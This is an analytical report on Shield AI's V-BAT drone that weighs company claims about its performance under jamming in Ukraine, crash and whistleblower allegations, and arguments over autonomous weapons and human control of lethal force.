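In March 2025 the V-BAT flew in support of the US Army's 82nd Airborne Division at Project Convergence Capstone 5, a multinational military experiment at Fort Irwin in California's Mojave Desert. Shield AI reported on 1 April that the drone had "excelled against active jammers". Defence Blog's *V-BAT drone proves resilient in US Army combat test* stated the result as fact in its headline, but the article attributed it to the company and quoted no one from the Army.

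An Army report could have been valuable, because the division had no drone to sell and could have compared the V-BAT with other aircraft. The company's release is a much weaker source. Its statement about the jammers omits their number, power and frequencies, and how accurately the drone navigated. The desert at Fort Irwin also has little cloud, which suits a downward-facing camera, so good results there would not show how well the V-BAT performs in a Ukrainian winter.

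### Crashes in the company's own fleet

On 5 June 2026 Reuters published *Drone crashes and severed fingers*, David Jeans's investigation into Shield AI. Jeans interviewed 21 former employees, industry executives and investors, and reviewed a whistleblower complaint, a lawsuit and company presentations. Two people with knowledge of the matter told him that over 18 months, crashes in testing or training had destroyed more than 50 of the roughly 200 upgraded V-BATs in the company's internal fleet.

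Shield AI did not comment on that figure. It told Reuters that "operational mishaps are common" for a drone like the V-BAT, and that its customers had experienced only 10 since early 2025, when it upgraded the aircraft. It did not describe the 10 or explain what it counted as a mishap. If a V-BAT disappears over Russian-held territory, for example, its owner may never learn whether a missile, a jammer or an engine fault brought it down.

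The company also said that the V-BAT had flown 18,000 hours since 2019. If that total includes testing, it gives a rough limit on how reliable the internal fleet can have been:

18,000 hours ÷ 50 crashes = 360 hours per crash

That is one crash for every 30 twelve-hour flights. The real record must have been worse, because customers and older aircraft flew many of those hours.

Engineers do lose aircraft when they test new equipment, and Jeans did not place any of the crashes in Ukraine. Most involved a newer version of the aircraft than the one that flew there in 2024. The newer version has a different engine and can carry 40 lb of payload instead of 25 lb, according to Janes. Jeans gave no breakdown of causes, so the total doesn't show whether the crashes resulted from failures in the navigation software or from something more ordinary. A V-BAT crash-landed on a runway at a NATO-led event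 in Portugal in September 2025. In February 2026 the company announced a several-week pause in flights to investigate a series of crashes, one of which had started a grass fire in Texas.

One incident, in July 2025, did involve autonomy. Shield AI was testing software that should let a V-BAT detect and avoid other aircraft. The drone failed to detect a Cessna carrying two employees and one employee's young son, and the Cessna had to steer out of the way, two people told Jeans. The failure shows that the V-BAT's software could be good at one autonomous function and poor at another, but it is not direct evidence about the flights in Ukraine, because spotting a small aeroplane in the air is a different task from finding a position over land.

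### Jacob Miller's complaint

The most serious allegations come from Jacob Miller, a former product manager who filed a whistleblower complaint with the US Department of Labor in May 2026. He alleges that Shield AI misled the Greek military at one test by saying that software was flying a V-BAT when a person was controlling it. He also alleges that the company falsified or removed data in its mishap reports, which staff write after each crash. He says the altered data helped the company win contracts with the US Navy's aviation command and with Greece, Japan, Norway, Taiwan and Ukraine.

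Miller was in a position to know about the reports because he sat on the company's Mishap Review Board, which oversees investigations of crashes and faulty products, according to Claims Journal (2026). He says the company removed him from the board after he complained about aircraft safety. But he is also in a dispute with the company, and has filed a separate lawsuit in federal court in Texas that includes claims of sexual harassment and retaliation. The company put him on leave in December 2025, and he says it fired him for raising safety concerns.

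Shield AI told Reuters, "We believe these claims lack merit," and said it would defend itself vigorously. Ukraine declined to comment, and the other military customers named in the complaint did not respond. Ukraine's refusal is hard to interpret, since a government at war has many reasons not to discuss its suppliers. In 2025, the law firm Littler Mendelson investigated, on Shield AI's behalf, concerns about air safety and working conditions, but Reuters could not determine what it found.

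The Greek allegation concerns a different flight, and Jeans did not report that anyone was jamming the drone. It is relevant to the Ukraine claim because an observer on the ground can't easily tell whether software or a remote pilot is flying an aircraft. The Greek officers would have had to rely on what the company told them or ask for the flight logs. Manual piloting needs a working datalink, so if jammers had cut off all commands in Ukraine, nobody could have flown the V-BAT remotely. With a partial link, or a satellite link on later flights, a person could have done some of the flying.

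If staff altered mishap reports, as Miller alleges, the figure of 10 customer mishaps that Shield AI uses to defend its safety record may be too low, depending on how the company compiled it. The allegation has less bearing on the jamming test of June 2024, because Ukrainian testers ran the jammers on their own range and the Ukrainian military wrote a report. It matters more for results that rest on the company's word, such as the mission and target totals, the performance at Fort Irwin and most details of the August strike. Miller's claims don't show that any of these results is false, but they give a buyer good reason to ask for flight logs and records of losses before relying on the results.

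As of early December 2026, no ruling on the complaint or the lawsuit appears to be public. Romania's navy kept its $30 million agreement for the V-BAT even after a propeller severed two of a Romanian official's fingers in a training exercise in May. In October the US Navy added $150 million for the X-BAT, Shield AI's planned uncrewed fighter jet, according to *Shield AI expects to fly its unmanned fighter jet within months* (Williams, 2026). Jeans reviewed a presentation for the Indian government which indicated that the jet would use the same flight controls as the V-BAT.

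## How the claim is used in arguments about autonomous weapons

Supporters of AI pilots cite the V-BAT's flights in Ukraine in an argument that starts from jamming:

1. Jammers cut the link between a drone and its pilot on the ground.
2. A drone that depends on that pilot then gets lost or crashes.
3. Putting the pilot on board is no solution, because modern air defences make the flight too dangerous.
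4. Armed forces therefore need aircraft that AI can fly.

In Somerville's article, Dan Gwak asked how a plane is going to fly if nobody can sit in it or control it remotely. "There's only one answer, and that's AI," he said. Gwak sits on Shield AI's board and is a managing partner at Point72 Private Investments, which has invested in the company, so he stood to gain if buyers agreed. Shield AI's revenue in 2023 was $163 million, and Somerville wrote that a large sale to Ukraine would more than double it.

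Gwak's "only" is too strong, because cruise missiles have flown for decades with no pilot and no remote control. Mark Valentine of Skydio told the House Armed Services Committee that his company's drones navigate by comparing pictures, "much like an old Tomahawk". But the early Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, followed a route that planners loaded before launch. Shield AI says Hivemind can change its route in flight, which traditional autopilots can't do, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Shield AI and Destinus demonstrate Hivemind autonomous strike and teaming capabilities*. The case for AI is therefore stronger when a drone has to search for a mobile missile launcher than when it only has to reach a known place.

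### The claim in Congress

Within minutes of discussing the Ukraine mission at the September 2024 hearing, Brandon Tseng made three recommendations about Pentagon procurement. He said the Pentagon should describe its problems to companies and let them propose solutions, instead of issuing detailed specifications. He also wanted it to make more use of a provision in that year's House defence bill that favoured adding autonomy to new and existing aircraft. Finally, he said it should spend more on AI pilots, which he called "the single most important technology since stealth and GPS-guided munitions".

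The mission directly supports only the last of these, and it can't show how much money would be enough. Tseng said he would "surmise" that the department spent no more than $100 million on autonomy, and contrasted this with the $10 billion he said Tesla had invested in self-driving. Representative Matt Gaetz soon repeated the $100 million figure, crediting it to Tseng without saying it was a guess.

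No member asked Tseng what the V-BAT had found in Ukraine, who could confirm it or who had ordered the strike. The chairman, Mike Rogers, later listed two main lessons from Tseng's testimony, both about purchasing rules. The mission helped Tseng present himself as a supplier whose product had worked in a war, but the merits of most of his proposals didn't depend on it.

He also complained that organisers of American exercises sometimes promise to jam GPS and communications, then back out because they know too much equipment would fail. An exercise with real jamming would let the Pentagon compare the V-BAT with its rivals without relying on any company's account.

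Valentine told the same hearing that a Skydio drone had flown for 40 minutes in Ukraine, in the rain and under both jamming and spoofing, and had landed about 20 feet from its operator. Like Tseng, he was selling drones, but his account somewhat supports Tseng's general point that software can make up for the loss of GPS.

### Other ways to beat jamming

Gwak's argument assumes that nobody can control the drone remotely, but engineers have found several ways to keep a pilot connected.

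One way to avoid jamming is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable. The drone unwinds a thin glass fibre behind it, which carries commands and video as pulses of light, so a radio jammer does not affect the link. The pilot can also steer by landmarks on the video, which makes the loss of GPS less serious. Fibre works well for small attack drones near the front, which typically reach 10 to 20 km with it, but poorly for the V-BAT. The 140 km trip that Tseng described would need about 14 kg of fibre, at roughly 100 grams per kilometre with the spool, and the version that flew in 2024 could carry only about 11 kg. The V-BAT would also have to circle for hours without snagging or breaking the fibre.

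Better radios are another answer to jamming. In *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025), a trainer from Typhoon, a drone unit in Ukraine's National Guard, says some small attack drones carry two or three receivers on separate frequencies, with antennas that pick up differently oriented radio waves. If a jammer blocks one receiver, the pilot can use another. Skydio adopted frequency-hopping. If a radio hops among 100 channels and the jammer can't follow it, the jammer has to cover all of them and can put only a hundredth of its power into each.

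The trainer also pointed out that Russian jammers can't run around the clock, because power and people are short. Crews often switch them on only after detecting a drone, so a pilot who hits the target on the first attempt may finish before the jamming starts. That helps a small attack drone more than a V-BAT, which may spend eight hours or more over its search area.

A satellite link is the alternative to AI best suited to long flights. If V-BAT crews in Ukraine now use Starlink, as Anzalone reported, they have adopted this alternative themselves. Navigation software is still a valuable backup, but AI is only one of several useful defences against jamming.

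### Flying alone and attacking alone

Gwak was addressing how the plane would fly. His argument supports autonomous weapons only with the added premise that a drone without a link must also choose what to attack. The V-BAT's record in Ukraine doesn't support that premise. Navigating without GPS or a pilot is a separate capability from choosing targets, and in the published accounts people ordered the strikes. Tseng himself told Congress that the V-BAT "provides targets for those platforms to strike", referring to other aircraft.

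If a reconnaissance drone loses its link for a while, the worst result is usually a late report. An attack drone may lose its link seconds before impact, when it has no time to fly somewhere with less jamming and receive instructions, so it will miss unless it can finish the attack by itself.

Jamming also limits Ukraine's cheaper drones. An official told Reuters in July 2024 that most units flying small first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, hit their targets 30% to 50% of the time. The rate could be as low as 10% for new pilots, and jamming was the main problem. The official predicted a rate of about 80% with AI, according to the Reuters report, which The Christian Science Monitor carried as *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*. That increase from 10% to 80% would reduce the average number of drones needed to hit ten targets from about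 100 to 12 or 13. But the 80% rate was a forecast, and NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company that makes AI software for drones, said that jamming around valuable targets often made it impossible to confirm a strike on video.

With NORDA's software, the pilot selects a target through the drone's camera, and the drone then flies the rest of the way by itself. Some targeting work has moved on board, since the software must keep recognising the target as the drone approaches, but a person still decides what to attack. By November 2024 the company had sold more than 15,000 copies.

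This answers the objection only if the link lasts until the pilot has seen the target. Suppose a crew sends an attack drone 100 km behind the front to look for missile launchers, and it loses contact on the way. The crew can program it beforehand to return in that case, or to attack anything its software classifies as a launcher. With the second instruction, people still choose the area and the type of target, but software determines whether a particular vehicle qualifies. An argument that uses jamming to justify autonomous targeting has to rest on cases like this, and the V-BAT's August 2024 mission was not one of them.

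### From finding targets to striking them

Shield AI has since begun giving the V-BAT a more direct role in attacks. In September 2025 it started testing the drone in Ukraine with a loitering munition, a one-way drone that can circle before it dives at a target. The V-BAT passes target data to the munition, made by a Ukrainian company that Rozouvan did not name. James Lythgoe of Shield AI told her that the company wanted to own "the full kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to hitting it. In context he meant that Shield AI and its partner would supply every step, and a person could still approve each attack. Rozouvan's report does not cover who gives that approval. Lythgoe expected the pair to be in service by the end of 2025, but Shield AI does not appear to have announced that they were.

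A second project pairs the V-BAT with drones from Destinus, a Dutch defence company. *Shield AI and Destinus Partner to Integrate Hivemind* (ASDNews, 2025) reports that the companies planned to put Hivemind on the Hornet, a drone that can intercept other drones, and on the Ruta, a cruise missile. Both would share information with the V-BAT and receive new target data in flight.

The tests so far have been more limited. On 15 June 2026 Shield AI (2026) announced that the Hornet had demonstrated "autonomous collaborative strike capabilities" at Segovia in Spain. Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* reports that the V-BAT itself flew with several Hornets in Oklahoma and relayed data between the aircraft. Defense Daily reported that the work was meant to prepare for more testing in Ukraine with a strike platform.

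Shield AI has said more about human control in this project than in the Ukrainian one. Operators kept "on-the-loop" authority throughout the flights, according to Shield AI's *Powered by Hivemind*. This usually means a person supervises the system and can stop it, while "in the loop" means the system needs a person's approval before it attacks. Particle News' *Shield AI and Destinus Validate Autonomous Collaborative Strike on Hornet* describes the Hornet's final manoeuvres as "operator-commanded", which would be closer control, but that page is an automated summary and so a weak source for such an important detail.

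The difference between the two arrangements matters most under jamming. A drone that needs approval to attack can't do so once it loses its link, but one that needs only the absence of a veto can carry on, and its supervisor can no longer stop it. A company that sells drones for places without communications should therefore explain what they do when they lose contact with their supervisor. Shield AI's assurance in ASDNews' *Shield AI's Hivemind Demos Flight on Destinus Hornet* (2026) that Hivemind "augments human decision makers, rather than replacing them" doesn't cover that case.

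The V-BAT may also carry weapons. Rogoway (2025) reported plans for this in April 2025, in *MQ-35 V-BAT's Capabilities Grow, Micro Guided Munitions Coming Next Year*. In January 2026, Shield AI (2026) and the South Korean arms maker LIG Nex1 marked a contract to fit and test a small air-to-ground missile on the drone. Yet around the same time, according to DroneXL (2026), Tseng argued that advanced armed forces don't need an armed V-BAT. Without weapons, the drone can stay up longer and carry better cameras, and artillery or other aircraft can hit harder than any warhead it could lift. DroneXL's example was the Buk strike in Ukraine, so Shield AI's best-known success is also an argument for keeping the V-BAT unarmed, at least for armies with something like HIMARS.

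Greece is considering arming its V-BATs. On 27 July 2026 Shield AI signed a memorandum of understanding with ALTUS-LSA, a Greek drone maker, to fit each V-BAT with two KMB Hunter interceptors. The plan would turn the V-BAT into a combat drone, and the whole Greek fleet of 20 could eventually carry weapons, according to Δημητράτος (2026), in *V-BAT*. The Hunter flies at 300 km/h, nearly twice the V-BAT's top speed, and is intended partly to stop attack drones. It can also hit ground targets, according to Naftemporiki's *Greek defence firm ALTUS-LSA, US Shield AI sign strategic drone partnership*. Human approval matters more for ground attacks because a vehicle may be full of people, whereas an incoming drone has nobody on board.

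Neither company appears to have said publicly who would authorise a launch. The deal also covers ALTUS's command-and-control system, so operators will have some role, but that could mean approving each shot or only setting the patrol area. For now the Greek V-BATs do reconnaissance. *Shield to provide additional V-BATs for Hellenic Navy* (Bahtic, 2026) describes the existing fleet's work as surveillance over land and sea. NATO's procurement agency ordered more of the aircraft in November 2026.

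### Who should decide to kill

Tseng opposes letting machines decide whether to use lethal force. A former Navy SEAL who had faced that decision himself, he told MacColl (2024), in *Shield AI's Founder on Death, Drones in Ukraine*, that it "will always be a human decision". In Masters of Scale's *AI warfare and the race for a million-drone army*, he called it "100% a human decision". MacColl contrasted him with Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of the weapons company Anduril, who had implied that fully autonomous weapons were no worse than land mines.

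But Tseng also told MacColl that one person could command a million drones. If one drone in a thousand found a target during the same hour, that person would have 3.6 seconds to consider each of 1,000 attacks, too little time to examine the evidence properly. The commander would have to share the decisions with many other people or approve whole groups of attacks at once. With group approval, "a human decision" would mean much less than it did for a SEAL looking at one target.

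In a written statement published by Senator Chuck Schumer's office, Tseng cited a Pentagon directive that requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". He said that Shield AI built its products accordingly. The quoted words do not require a person to approve every attack.

MacColl asked Tseng what would happen if the United States changed its position. "I think it's a crazy hypothetical," he replied. In *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing*, published in March 2026, Human Rights Watch said that a Pentagon memo on AI issued that January had apparently dropped the requirement for human judgment. If that reading is right, Tseng's personal view may now be stricter than the policy he cited. An American directive also does not bind Greece or Ukraine when they use drones they own.

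No critic of autonomous weapons appears to have used the V-BAT's flights in Ukraine as an example. Human Rights Watch was criticising Pentagon policy. The nearest thing to a criticism of the V-BAT itself is an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards, *Greece and US Firms Develop Armed Autonomous Drones with AI Targeting*, which describes the Greek project as an attempt to build drones that attack "without human intervention". However, an AI system wrote the entry, the OECD does not present it as its own view, and neither Δημητράτος nor Naftemporiki reported that the companies had such a plan.
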